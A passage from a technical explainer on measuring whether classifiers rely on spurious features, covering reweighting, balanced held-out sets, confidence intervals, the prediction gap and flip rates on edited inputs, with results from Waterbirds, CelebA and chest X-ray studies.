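Researchers often recommend subsampling for training, but subsampling a held-out set only loses information. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) reports that making networks larger reduced worst-group error when the training data were subsampled, but increased it when the data were reweighted. Idrissi and colleagues also recommend trying subsampling first, partly because reweighted training needed careful early stopping. These are reasons to subsample training data, since a large network can memorise a few heavily weighted examples. They don't apply to a held-out set because the classifier doesn't learn from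 the examples it is tested on.

### Reweighting

Reweighting keeps every example but counts some more than others. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, give each example the weight

*w*(*y*, *a*) = P(*y*)P(*a*) / P(*y*, *a*).

The numerator is how often the group would occur if class and attribute were independent, and the denominator is how often it does occur. Makar and colleagues prove that the weighted average loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss on data in which class and attribute are independent but each keeps its original frequencies. The same weights also give an accuracy estimate, which is the total weight of the correctly classified examples divided by the total weight of all examples.

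In the earlier worked example, 95% of the 1,000 examples are aligned. Each class and each attribute value makes up half of the data, so the numerator of every weight is 0.25. Aligned examples get a weight of 0.25/0.475 ≈ 0.53, and conflicting examples get a weight of 0.25/0.025 = 10. The weighted accuracy is 81.75%, the same as on a set with equal groups.

However, the 50 conflicting examples now carry half of the total weight, so the estimate is much less precise than one from 1,000 balanced examples. Survey statisticians measure this loss with the *effective sample size*, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights:

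*n*ₑ = (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*².

Here the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 5,263, so the effective sample size is 1,000,000/5,263 ≈ 190. When both classes and both attribute values are equally common, the formula simplifies to 4*c*(1 − *c*)*n*, where *c* is the share of conflicting examples.

| Conflicting share of 1,000 examples | Weight of a conflicting example | Effective sample size |
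|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1,000 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 640 |
| 10% | 5 | 360 |
| 5% | 10 | 190 |
| 1% | 50 | 40 |

Subsampling the same 1,000 examples would leave 100, so reweighting retains almost twice as much information about the average. If accuracy is 90% in every group, the standard error of the balanced average is 2.2 percentage points with reweighting and 3.0 with subsampling. But no weighting can make the accuracy estimate for a conflicting group more precise, because each of these groups still has only 25 examples.

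When the classes are unequal, these weights produce independence but not equal groups. A developer can also make the groups equal by replacing the numerator with one divided by the number of groups, but this reduces precision further. For 1,000 images in the Waterbirds training proportions, the effective sample size is about 250 for independence and about 136 for equal groups.

Reweighting and subsampling fail if a group is empty, so Makar and colleagues assume that every combination of class and attribute occurs in the data. Tsirigotis and colleagues studied what happens when some combinations are missing from the training data, using photographs of a robotic arm holding coloured objects. The classifier had to name the object's shape, and some combinations of shape and colour appeared only in the test. Most existing correction methods did no better than ordinary training. For a held-out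 set, the only remedy is to collect or create the missing examples.

Makar and colleagues also tested the weights on networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, using training data in which the patient's sex predicted the right class 90% of the time. On test data without that correlation, networks trained normally had an average AUC of 0.62 over five runs, and weighting the training loss raised it to 0.69. The standard error of the first figure is 0.066, so the improvement could be due to chance. The full method, which also penalizes differences between the network's internal features for the two sexes, reached 0.75. The researchers added this penalty partly because weighted estimates vary so much from sample to sample.

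### Random assignment

Someone who can set the attribute directly can assign it at random. Sagawa and colleagues did something close to this when they built Waterbirds. They cut out each bird using outlines supplied with the original photographs, then pasted it onto a picture of an ocean, a lake, a bamboo forest or a broadleaf forest. Because they chose the backgrounds, they could split the validation and test images equally between water and forest backgrounds. They note that they could do this only for Waterbirds, because they couldn't generate more examples of the rare groups in their other datasets.

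If class labels are available, the developer can assign the backgrounds separately within each class and get an exact balance. If they aren't, a coin toss for each image still makes the background independent of the class, because the coin does not depend on what the image shows, but the balance then holds only on average. Suppose an unlabeled set contains 100 waterbirds and 100 landbirds, and a random half of the images get a water background. The number of waterbirds on water will usually be between 43 and 57.

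Random assignment can also happen before anyone takes a picture. If a clinic sends patients to one of two scanners at random, the scanner is independent of the disease even when the diagnoses are still unknown. But many attributes are hard to assign. Nobody can randomise a patient's sex, and editing an image to change an attribute may leave traces that affect the classifier.

### How anyone knows that an unlabelled set is balanced

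A developer who knows that a set is balanced has *aggregate* information about its labels, even if no example is labeled. For instance, a developer who knows that each of four groups has 25 examples knows the joint frequencies of class and attribute, but not the class of any single example.

The information is valuable because predictions alone are ambiguous. Suppose a classifier predicts "waterbird" for 60% of the images with water backgrounds and 40% of those with land backgrounds. If waterbirds make up the same share of both groups, the classifier must be making mistakes that depend on the background. But if they make up 60% of the first group and 40% of the second, it may be making no mistakes.

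The developer therefore needs a guarantee that the set is balanced. A hospital could use its diagnoses to draw 50 scans from each group, then withhold the diagnoses for confidentiality. A company could commission texts, ask for equal numbers with and without negation in each class, and pass them on without the class labels. With random assignment, the procedure provides the guarantee. The developer should always ask for the exact group counts and how the supplier obtained them, because an error in the counts could be mistaken for an error in the classifier.

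Guessing the groups from a network's behaviour is a poor way to build a balanced held-out set. TAB, a method from Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, tries to balance a training set without group labels. It records each training example's loss throughout a first round of training, splits each class into two clusters by these records, and repeats examples from the smaller cluster until the clusters are equal in size. On both Waterbirds and CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, the smaller clusters contained only about 41% of the conflicting examples. After the repetition, conflicting examples made up 66% of the Waterbirds set and 9% of the CelebA set, instead of the 50% in a balanced set. The method still raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 11 points, so a rough balance can help in training, but it would not be safe to interpret unlabelled predictions on such a set as if it were balanced.

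### How many examples each group needs

If a classifier gets 45 of 50 examples in a group right, its observed accuracy is 90%, but its true accuracy could be several points higher or lower. The *Wilson interval* gives a range of plausible values. For an observed accuracy *p* on *n* examples, it runs between the two values of

[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

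where *z* = 1.96 for a 95% interval. About 95% of intervals calculated in this way contain the true accuracy. For 45 of 50, the interval is about 79% to 96%.

The more familiar formula, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), works badly for small groups with high accuracy. With 50 correct out of 50, its width is zero, implying that the classifier never errs. If the true error rate is *e*, the chance of no errors in 50 examples is (1 − *e*)⁵⁰, which falls to 5% when *e* is 5.8%. So a perfect score on 50 examples is still consistent with an error rate of up to 5.8% at 95% confidence.

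| Examples per group | Total for four groups | 95% Wilson interval if 90% are correct | Highest error rate allowed if all are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 70% to 97% | 13.9% |
| 50 | 200 | 79% to 96% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 400 | 83% to 94% | 3.0% |
| 200 | 800 | 85% to 93% | 1.5% |
| 400 | 1,600 | 87% to 93% | 0.7% |

These figures assume that the examples are independent. Five scans of one patient contain less information than scans of five patients, so a developer should count patients rather than scans.

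The right size depends on how large a fault the developer needs to detect. To compare an aligned group with true accuracy *p*₁ and a conflicting group with true accuracy *p*₂, the number of examples needed in each is roughly

*n* ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a test at the 5% level. A drop from 98% to 60%, like the one for waterbirds in the worked example, needs only about 15 examples per group, although the formula is crude for samples this small. A drop from 95% to 85% needs about 140 per group, and a drop from 95% to 90% needs about 430. Small sets can therefore reveal strong reliance on a shortcut but cannot rule out weak reliance.

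Aligned examples are usually plentiful, so the groups don't have to be the same size for this comparison. If the aligned group is so large that we know its accuracy almost exactly, the first term in the brackets drops out. Detecting the drop from 95% to 90% then takes about 280 conflicting examples instead of 430. A developer with a fixed budget should generally spend most of it on the conflicting groups.

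### The lowest of several accuracies

Worst-group accuracy also tends to be too low in small sets, because the lowest of several noisy scores is often low partly by chance. Suppose a classifier has a true accuracy of 90% in all four groups, and the developer tests it on 25 examples from each. The lowest observed accuracy will average about 84%, and in about one such test in three, at least one group will score 80% or lower. With 100 examples per group, the lowest accuracy will average about 87%.

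Fixing the comparison in advance avoids this bias. A developer who suspects that the model relies on the background can decide before the test to report the groups whose background conflicts with the label, even if another group scores lower. Without a suspected shortcut, the developer can find the worst group on one half of the set and measure its accuracy on the other half. In either case, it helps to report the accuracy and interval for every group, because the lowest accuracy alone doesn't show how small the group was.

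The number of groups grows quickly with the number of attributes. Three attributes with two values each and two classes make 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 groups, or 800 examples at 50 per group. Sagawa and colleagues used five attributes in one training experiment on CelebA, which made 64 groups. Adding groups also lowers the expected value of the lowest measured group accuracy. With 16 groups of 25 examples, all at a true accuracy of 90%, that expected value is about 78%.

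A balanced set needs fewer examples if each attribute is independent of the class and of the other attributes, but not every group is large enough to evaluate separately. If a developer randomly assigns three binary attributes to 200 examples, half from each class, each of the 16 groups will have only about 12 examples. But for any single attribute, about 50 examples will share each combination of class and attribute value. This is enough to check the attributes one at a time, though not to measure how several shortcuts act together.

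### Reusing the set

A balanced set gives an unbiased estimate only while nobody has used it to make decisions about the classifier. Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a classifier, tests them all on the same 200 balanced examples and keeps the one with the highest score. If every version has a true accuracy of 90% and their errors are independent, that version will score about 93% on average. The inflation is smaller when versions share many errors, as versions of one classifier usually do, but repeated rounds of changes and tests increase it.

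For each method on Waterbirds, Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings and trained each for 360 passes through the data. They chose the combination and stopping point with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set, so they compared up to 18,000 candidates per method. They reported accuracy on a separate test set, which keeps this selection from inflating the published figures.

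Choosing between versions of a model may take fewer examples than measuring the accuracy of the one chosen. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) present a method (JTT) that trains a network briefly, then trains a second one with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. They chose its settings with validation sets of different sizes and measured the result on the usual test set. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 86.7% with the full validation set, 84.0% with a fifth of it, 86.9% with a tenth (119 images) and 76.0% with a twentieth (about 60 images). The dip at a fifth suggests that differences of two or three points are noise, but the drop at a twentieth is much larger. On CelebA, where a twentieth is still 993 images, accuracy did not fall.

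Developers should divide the balanced set before looking at any results. They can use one part to choose between models, but should leave the other untouched until the final test. With four groups, a set of 200 examples leaves only 25 per group in each half, so a developer who expects to tune the classifier needs to collect more from the start.

Retraining on the balanced set also means it can no longer serve as a held-out test, and the retraining may not even help. Ahsan and colleagues tried a known repair on their skin images, retraining the last layer of a network on balanced data. With 25 images per group, worst-group accuracy for one network fell from 33.5% to 20.6%; with 200 per group, it rose to 73.0%. Twenty-five images per group would have been enough to reveal the original fault but were too few to correct it this way.

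### Reshuffled and unseen backgrounds

A developer can break the link between birds and backgrounds by redistributing the backgrounds from the training data or by adding new ones. The two sets test different things. If a classifier fails on birds in front of unfamiliar city streets, it may have relied on the old backgrounds, or it may just perform poorly on city streets.

A bachelor's thesis by Hidayat (2026), *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, compares the two designs directly. Hidayat placed silhouettes of handwritten digits on small photographs. In training, each of the ten digits had its own set of *N* photographs, so the background alone identified the digit. For one test set, Hidayat kept the same photographs but shuffled which digits they went with. For another, he used photographs that were not used in training. The thesis also compares single networks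 with ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks.

| Test backgrounds (*N* = 4) | Accuracy of one network | Accuracy of an ensemble of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Reshuffled | 37.5% | 42.1% |
| Unseen | 45.7% | 67.6% |

The reshuffled test shows that the ensemble still relied on the shortcut, although a developer who tested only on unseen backgrounds would conclude that it had largely overcome it. This is probably because a familiar photograph can lead all the networks in the ensemble to the same wrong digit, while an unseen photograph is not consistently associated with any digit, so the networks make different mistakes that partly cancel out. The experiment covers one artificial task, but it averages over five generated datasets and four training runs on each, and the ensemble's 25.5-point gap is far larger than its uncertainty.

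Hidayat also measured how often the prediction matched the digit paired with the image's background in training. With *N* = 8, this rate fell from 26.9% for one network to 16.3% for the ensemble, while accuracy on the reshuffled set rose from 71.3% to 88.4%. The ensemble's two figures add up to more than 100%, so some images in the reshuffled set must have kept a matching background. Even a classifier that ignored the background would have a rate above zero, so a developer who uses this measure should first subtract the share of matching examples.

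Tsirigotis and colleagues formally state the underlying condition that examples within each group must look the same in the test as in the training data, and only the frequencies of the groups may change. Reshuffling the old backgrounds satisfies this condition, but adding new ones violates it. If the classifier will be used on images with new backgrounds, a second set with those backgrounds is worth building, but the developer should report its results separately.

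### Benchmarks that are already balanced

Published methods that claim to need no group labels often depend indirectly on a balanced set. A researcher who picks the version with the highest average accuracy on the evenly split Waterbirds validation set favours versions that rely less on the background, even if they never look at a group label. Sagawa and colleagues explained that they chose the even split to compare training methods under stable settings, and they warned that tuning could be harder and noisier with a skewed validation set.

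Other methods use the validation group labels directly, and this greatly affects their results. Liu and colleagues designed JTT to train without group labels, but chose its settings by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. When they used average validation accuracy instead, worst-group test accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Idrissi and colleagues compared seven methods, including ordinary training, and found that removing attribute labels from the validation set lowered each method's worst-group accuracy, averaged over four datasets, by 10.4 to 24.4 points.

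Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues explain why a skewed validation set leads to poor choices. As a network learns to stop relying on the background, its accuracy rises on conflicting examples but can dip for a while on aligned ones. Because most of the examples are aligned, average accuracy dips too, and a rule that stops training when average accuracy stops improving may keep the earlier, more biased version.

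To remove the hidden information, they reweighted the Waterbirds validation images to match the training mix, as they did with the test images. They also searched for new settings for each method, because settings copied from earlier papers could carry over group information from the validation sets used to choose them. JTT then had a worst-group accuracy of 44.5% on Waterbirds, no better than ordinary training at 44.9%. The best settings in the same search scored about 1.36 times as high, but choosing by average validation accuracy did not find them. A developer whose validation data are skewed should therefore expect results closer to these than to the published ones.

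## Measuring reliance on a known attribute without class labels

If a developer has a balanced set and knows the attribute value of every example, they can measure how much a classifier relies on that attribute without any class labels. The measure is the prediction gap:

gap = P(pred = 1 | *a* = 1) − P(pred = 1 | *a* = 0).

On a group-balanced set, the gap equals the mean accuracy on the aligned groups minus the mean accuracy on the conflicting groups. It therefore measures how much accuracy the classifier loses when the attribute points to the wrong class, even though nobody knows which individual predictions are wrong.

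### Why the gap equals a difference in accuracy

The derivation needs only basic probability and does not come from a published paper. Let *A*₁₀ be the accuracy on examples with class 1 and attribute value 0, and name the other three groups in the same way. If attribute and class are independent and the classes are equal in size, half of the inputs with each attribute value belong to class 1. The classifier predicts class 1 for the class 1 examples it gets right and the class 0 examples it gets wrong, so

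P(pred = 1 | *a* = 1) = ½*A*₁₁ + ½(1 − *A*₀₁),

P(pred = 1 | *a* = 0) = ½*A*₁₀ + ½(1 − *A*₀₀).

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

gap = ½(*A*₁₁ + *A*₀₀) − ½(*A*₁₀ + *A*₀₁).

The first bracket contains the aligned groups and the second contains the conflicting ones. The table applies this to the earlier example, where the four accuracies were 98%, 60%, 70% and 99%.

| Background | Waterbirds classified as waterbirds | Landbirds classified as waterbirds | All images classified as waterbirds |
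|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 98% | 30% | 64% |
| Land | 60% | 1% | 30.5% |
| Difference | 38 points | 29 points | 33.5 points |

Without class labels, the developer sees only the last column. Mean accuracy is 98.5% in the aligned groups and 65% in the conflicting groups, also a difference of 33.5 points.

The gap is the average of the background's effects on the two classes. If the classes differ in size but are still independent of the attribute, the average is weighted by class size. With 20% waterbirds, the gap would be 0.2 × 38 + 0.8 × 29 = 30.8 points.

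The gap also puts an upper limit on the classifier's accuracy. Accuracy on the aligned groups cannot exceed 100%, so with a gap of 33.5 points, mean accuracy is at most 66.5% on the conflicting groups and 83.25% on the whole balanced set. The true values in the example are 65% and 81.75%. The gap gives no equally useful lower limit, because a classifier can make many mistakes unrelated to the attribute.

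A developer who also knows the average accuracy on an ordinary validation set can estimate the mean accuracy for the aligned groups and for the conflicting groups. In the example, 95% of the ordinary set is aligned and average accuracy is 96.8%. The aligned accuracy is therefore 96.8% + 0.05 × 33.5 points, or about 98.5%, and the conflicting accuracy is 33.5 points lower, or about 65%. This assumes that the examples within each group are similar in the balanced and ordinary sets, and that in the ordinary set the two aligned groups are equal in size, as are the two conflicting groups.

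### How precise the gap is

Suppose the developer tests *n* independently drawn inputs for each attribute value, and the classifier predicts class 1 at rates *p*₁ and *p*₀. The standard error of the gap is

√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*].

With 100 inputs per attribute value and rates of 64% and 30.5%, the standard error of the gap is about 6.7 points. The 95% interval runs from about 20 to 47 points, so 200 unlabelled images are enough to show that the gap is real but not to measure it precisely.

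The true standard error is smaller if the set meets exact quotas. In an independent sample of 100 water images, the number of waterbirds varies by chance. This changes the overall rate, because the classifier predicts "waterbird" for 98% of waterbirds on water but only 30% of landbirds on water. A quota of exactly 50 waterbirds and 50 landbirds removes this source of variation, and the standard error falls to about 4.9 points. The developer cannot calculate this smaller figure without class labels, because it depends on the rates within each class, but can still safely report the larger figure, since it overstates the uncertainty.

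The next table shows the smallest gap that a test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting. It uses the formula for independent inputs and assumes that the classifier predicts class 1 about half the time.

| Inputs per attribute value | Standard error | Detectable gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10.0 points | 28 points |
| 100 | 7.1 points | 20 points |
| 200 | 5.0 points | 14 points |
| 400 | 3.5 points | 10 points |
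| 1,600 | 1.8 points | 5 points |

### Faults that leave no gap

A small gap is reassuring only if other evidence shows that the classifier can do the task. A classifier that always predicts "waterbird" has a gap of zero, although it gets every landbird wrong, and one that guesses at random has no gap on average. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) penalised a network during training on MNLI, a set of sentence pairs, when its predictions varied with the presence of negation words. When the penalty was too strong, the network gave the same answer for every pair, and its worst-group accuracy fell to zero.

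Opposite effects in the two classes can also cancel out. Suppose a classifier detects a disease from scans made by two scanners. On the sharper scanner it is 95% accurate in both classes, so it flags 95% of patients with the disease and 5% of those without it. On the other it is 70% accurate in both classes, so it flags 70% and 30%. The overall rate is 50% on both scanners, so the gap is zero despite a 25-point difference in accuracy. The gap detects an attribute that pushes predictions towards one class, but misses one that reduces accuracy equally in both classes.

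The attribute's effects on individual inputs within a class can also cancel out. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) shows that a zero gap puts no limit on how many predictions would change if the attribute changed. In one of its examples, the outcome is positive half the time for both attribute values, yet changing the attribute would reverse every outcome.

Their formulas also give the possible range of the flip rate when the gap isn't zero. If the attribute is assigned at random, the flip rate is at least the size of the gap and at most the smaller of *p*₁ + *p*₀ and 2 − *p*₁ − *p*₀. In the worked example, changing the background could reverse anywhere from 33.5% to 94.5% of predictions. Narrowing this range requires pairing each image with an edited copy that has a different background and comparing the two predictions.

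Researchers often assume that exact cancellation doesn't happen. Anthis and Veitch (2023) call this assumption faithfulness in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*. The assumption is reasonable because exact cancellation would require a coincidence, but partial cancellation would not. If a background raises the rate of positive predictions by 20 points in one class and lowers it by 14 in another equally common class, the overall gap is 3 points, which is too small for most balanced sets to detect.

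Converting scores into predictions can hide reliance too. Suppose a water background raises a landbird's score for "waterbird" from 0.05 to 0.40. With a threshold of 0.5, the prediction is still "landbird". For this reason, Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, compare predicted probabilities instead of thresholded predictions. A developer who has the scores can report the difference in mean score alongside the gap, although this is not a difference in accuracy.

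### When the balance is wrong

As noted earlier, even a classifier that makes no mistakes has a gap if attribute and class are not independent. This gap equals the difference in class rates:

P(*y* = 1 | *a* = 1) − P(*y* = 1 | *a* = 0).

In a chest X-ray experiment, Makar and D'Amour sampled their training data so that 30% of patients had pneumonia, 90% of those with pneumonia were women, and 90% of those without it were men. About 79% of the women and 5% of the men therefore had pneumonia, so a perfect detector would predict pneumonia for women at a rate about 75 percentage points higher than for men. More generally, they prove that when class and attribute are correlated, even the best classifier that ignores the attribute must make positive predictions at different rates for the attribute's two values, provided that its predictions depend on the class at all.

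Smaller errors in the balance have a more limited effect. Let *d* be the difference in class rates, and suppose that both classes are equally common on average across the two attribute values. A short calculation from the definitions gives

observed gap = balanced gap + *d*(2*A* − 1),

where *A* is the mean accuracy over the four groups. If 55% of the water images and 45% of the land images in the worked example showed waterbirds, the observed gap would be 33.5 + 10 × 0.635 ≈ 39.9 points. With the percentages reversed, it would be about 27.2.

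Because 2*A* − 1 lies between −1 and 1, an imbalance of *d* changes the gap by at most *d*. A developer who trusts the supplier's counts only to within 5 points can therefore widen the interval by 5 points at each end. The balancing weights described earlier can't correct the imbalance, because calculating them requires the class frequencies for each attribute value and applying them requires each example's class.

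### When the attribute values are wrong

Errors in the recorded attribute usually make the gap too small. Suppose someone records the wrong background for a random share *e* of the images in a balanced set. Of the images recorded as water, a share 1 − *e* really show water and a share *e* show land. The rate of positive predictions for these images is (1 − *e*)*p*₁ + *e**p*₀, and for those recorded as land it is (1 − *e*)*p*₀ + *e**p*₁. The difference is

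(1 − 2*e*)(*p*₁ − *p*₀).

If 10% of the background labels are wrong, the gap in the worked example shrinks from 33.5 to 26.8 points, and it falls to zero if half are wrong.

*Noise-tolerant fair classification* (Lamy, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) proves a more general version in which the two kinds of error can have different rates. If a share *α* of the inputs recorded as 1 are really 0, and a share *β* of those recorded as 0 are really 1, the gap is multiplied by 1 − *α* − *β*. For example, medical notes might mention a chest drain only when there is one, but omit some drains. If 20% of the scans recorded as having no drain actually show one, the gap is multiplied by 0.8.

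A developer who knows the error rates can divide the observed gap by this factor to recover the true gap, but this also increases the standard error. In the example with 10% random errors and 100 inputs per attribute value, the corrected gap has a standard error of about 8.5 points instead of 6.7. The correction works only if the errors are unrelated to the classifier's behaviour. It would not work, for example, if annotators misread the background mostly in dark images and the classifier also fails on dark images.

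### More than two classes

With several classes, the simplest approach is to choose the class associated with the attribute and combine the others. In MNLI, negation words are associated with contradiction, so a developer can compare how often the classifier predicts contradiction with and without them. If the three classes are equally common and independent of negation, the gap is one-third of the increase in the true positive rate plus two-thirds of the increase in the false positive rate. For instance, if negation raised the true positive rate from 80% to 92% and the false positive rate from 5% to 14%, the gap would be 4 + 6 = 10 percentage points.

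Sometimes each class has its own attribute value, such as one typical background for each of *K* animals. The developer can then measure *M*, the share of predictions that match the background, as Hidayat did with digits. For a balanced set, a rescaled version is

(*KM* − 1) / (*K* − 1),

which is 0 for a classifier that ignores the background and 1 for one that uses nothing else. With two classes it equals the prediction gap. With three classes and *M* = 50%, it is 25%.

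In terms of errors, this version equals the share of conflicting examples that the classifier assigns to the background's class, minus the average rate at which it predicts each wrong class on aligned examples. It no longer equals a difference in accuracy, because the classifier can mistake a conflicting example for a third animal unrelated to the background.

### Demographic parity

Researchers in algorithmic fairness use the same quantity to compare groups of people. A classifier satisfies *demographic parity* if it gives positive predictions at the same rate for each value of a protected attribute, such as sex or race. Anthis and Veitch cite a 2009 paper by Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy for the definition. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) defines the "demographic parity gap" as the absolute value of the prediction gap. Keeping the sign is better for detecting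 shortcuts, because it shows whether the attribute shifts predictions in the direction the training data would suggest. The absolute value also averages above zero when there is no true gap. With 100 inputs per attribute value, chance alone would produce an average absolute gap of almost 6 points.

In fairness research, demographic parity is a goal that people may choose or reject, and it can conflict with accuracy when the groups have different class rates. On a balanced set, the class rates are equal by design, so the conflict disappears and a gap between the groups' predicted class rates is evidence of error.

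A related criterion called *equalized odds* requires equal rates of positive predictions within each class, so checking it needs class labels. On a balanced set, a classifier that satisfies equalized odds also satisfies demographic parity, but the two-scanner example shows that the reverse is not true.

Fairness audits also show that the gap depends on which people are in the test set. *P2NIA* (2025) finds that an auditor who tests an income classifier trained on data from California on people from another state gets a considerably biased estimate. A balanced set likewise measures the gap only for the kinds of examples it contains.

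### When independence is the right condition

Veitch and colleagues call a classifier *counterfactually invariant* to an attribute if its prediction for an input would have been the same had the attribute been different. Nobody can observe both versions of a naturally occurring input, so they studied which patterns invariance should produce in predictions on ordinary data. They found that these patterns depend on how the data arose.

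In an *anti-causal* task, the class helps to produce the input, as a disease produces signs on an X-ray. In a *causal* task, the input helps to produce the class, as when readers decide whether a product review is helpful after reading it. A common cause or *selection* may also link the attribute and class. Selection means that both affect which examples enter the dataset. The second column below summarises their theorem. The third column extends it, beyond what their paper covers, to a set balanced by choosing examples within each group.

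| How the data arose | What must hold if the classifier ignores the attribute | Expected gap after balancing |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal | Predictions are independent of the attribute within each class | Zero |
| Causal, with a common cause but no selection | Predictions are independent of the attribute overall | Possibly not zero |
| Causal, with selection but no common cause, and a purely spurious link | Predictions are independent of the attribute within each class | Zero |

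A link is "purely spurious" here if, once the attribute is known, the part of the input that the attribute does not affect contains all the information about the class.

In the first and third cases, balancing makes the prediction gap a valid test. Within each class, the classifier predicts class 1 at the same rate for both attribute values. Both values also have the same mix of classes, so the overall rates must be equal.

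In the second case, balancing can create a gap where there was none. Suppose half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones are well written. Positive reviews are mostly of books, and book readers vote more generously. Among positive reviews, 80% of the well-written ones and 40% of the others are voted helpful. Among negative reviews, the figures are 60% and 20%. A classifier that predicts "helpful" exactly when a review is well written has no gap on these data. If a developer balances the set by choosing equal numbers from each group, the classifier predicts "helpful" for about 46% of the positive reviews and 54% of the negative ones, a gap of about −8 points, even though it ignores tone.

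The identity still holds in this example because accuracy on the conflicting groups is about 8 points higher, but that difference comes from which reviews the balancing selected. For such a task, the developer should measure the gap on the original data or assign the attribute at random.

Experiments by Veitch and colleagues support the distinction. In one, they altered common words in clothing reviews to carry information about an artificial attribute, then trained networks to predict the review score. This task is anti-causal, since people write a review to explain their score. The researchers penalised differences in predictions between attribute groups, either overall or within each score class. With the within-class penalty, switching the altered words changed as few as 1.4% of predictions. For the best network trained with the overall penalty, the figure was 2.8%, and that penalty also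 reduced accuracy. In another anti-causal task, based on real product reviews, the overall penalty made the networks more sensitive to changes in sentiment words. The training data in these experiments were not balanced, so forcing the overall gap to zero was the wrong goal.

Anthis and Veitch found similar results when they added an artificial attribute to a dataset of adults' incomes and built classifiers designed not to depend on it. When the attribute affected only how the class was recorded, the gap was less than 0.1 points. When the class and the attribute both affected who was included, the gap was 13.2 points, almost entirely because the class rates differed. When other inputs and the attribute affected who was included, the gap was 14.3 points, and predictions also differed within classes. Balancing would remove the gap in the second case but probably not in the third.

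This problem also occurs with ordinary images. For example, if patients with chest drains tend to have larger lung collapses, a detector that looks only at the lungs could still differ in accuracy between the aligned and conflicting groups. A gap on a balanced set can therefore be attributed to the recorded attribute only if the groups are otherwise alike.

### Adding a few class labels

A small number of class labels can reveal effects that cancel out in the gap. Gao and Gronsbell (2025), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, express accuracy for each attribute value as

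1 − P(*y* = 1) − P(pred = 1) + 2P(*y* = 1 and pred = 1).

Without labels, a developer normally lacks two of these probabilities. In a balanced set, P(*y* = 1) is known to be one-half, so only the last is missing. For the water images in the worked example, accuracy is 1 − 0.5 − 0.64 + 2 × 0.49 = 84%, the average of 98% and 70%.

The developer therefore needs to label only the images that the classifier predicts to be waterbirds. In a balanced set with 100 images per background, that would mean labeling about 94 images instead of 200. The developer then counts the true waterbirds among them for each background, which gives the number of correct waterbird predictions, and uses the quotas to calculate the accuracy in all four groups. In the two-scanner example, the same procedure would reveal the difference that the gap did not show.

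If even this is too much work, Gao and Gronsbell offer a way to combine a small random sample of labelled examples with a large unlabelled set. For each attribute value, they use the labelled examples to model how the class depends on the classifier's score and other recorded information, then estimate the missing classes and average the results. In audits of medical records and medical images, this roughly halved the variance of the estimates compared with using the labelled examples alone, about as much as doubling the number of labels would. Even if the model is wrong, the estimates approach the true values as the labelled sample grows, provided the model includes the score and the prediction and both sets come from the same distribution.

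An earlier method, in *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?* (2020), also uses unlabelled data to reduce the error from small labelled samples. Gao and Gronsbell warn that this method depends on stronger assumptions about how scores relate to classes and can give precise but biased results when those assumptions fail.

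## Changing the suspected feature to see whether predictions follow

A developer who can't collect enough conflicting examples may be able to create them by editing existing ones. For instance, replacing the land behind a landbird with water turns an aligned example into a conflicting one. The developer then runs the classifier on both versions and measures the flip rate, the share of inputs whose prediction changes.

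### Why every flip contains an error

The flip rate can be measured without class labels because it compares predictions on two versions of the same input. If the edit changes only the background, both versions show the same bird, so they have the same true class. Two different predictions can't both be right, so every flip contains at least one error. With a flip rate of *f*, accuracy over the two versions together is at most 1 − *f*/2. For example, if the flip rate is 30%, accuracy is at most 85%, although the developer can't tell which prediction in each pair is wrong.

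Pairing also guarantees balance without class labels. Every bird appears once on water and once on land, so background and class are exactly independent, whatever the share of waterbirds.

The direction of the flips is informative too. Let *u* be the share of inputs whose prediction changes to class 1 when the attribute goes from 0 to 1, and let *d* be the share whose prediction changes to class 0. Then

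flip rate = *u* + *d*,

prediction gap = *u* − *d*.

If *u* and *d* are equal, the gap is zero no matter how large the flip rate is. The gap was zero in the earlier two-scanner example, but if every patient had a scan from both machines, at least 25% of the predictions would differ between the two scans.

Like a small gap, a low flip rate doesn't prove that a classifier is accurate.

### How pairing saves data

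Separate images differ in many ways besides the background, and this variation makes the prediction gap less precise. Pairing removes most of it, because the bird, its pose and its size are the same in both versions. For *n* pairs with flip rate *f* and gap *g*, the standard error of the gap is

√[(*f* − *g*²)/*n*].

Suppose moving birds from land to water changes 34.5% of predictions to "waterbird" and 1% to "landbird". The gap is 33.5 points, as in the worked example. Estimating it from 100 pairs gives a standard error of 4.9 points. With 200 separate images, 100 for each background, the standard error was 6.7 points.

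Pairing reduces the number of images needed by much more when the model relies only weakly on the feature. If 6% of predictions change in one direction and 1% in the other, roughly 210 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting the 5-point gap at the 5% level, compared with about 1,600 separate images for each background. The usual test is McNemar's, which uses only the inputs whose predictions changed and tests whether the two directions are equally common.

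If an edit changes none of 300 predictions, the true flip rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. But this limit applies only to that edit, and is useful only if the edit changed the suspected feature and nothing else in the input.

### A watermark on every image

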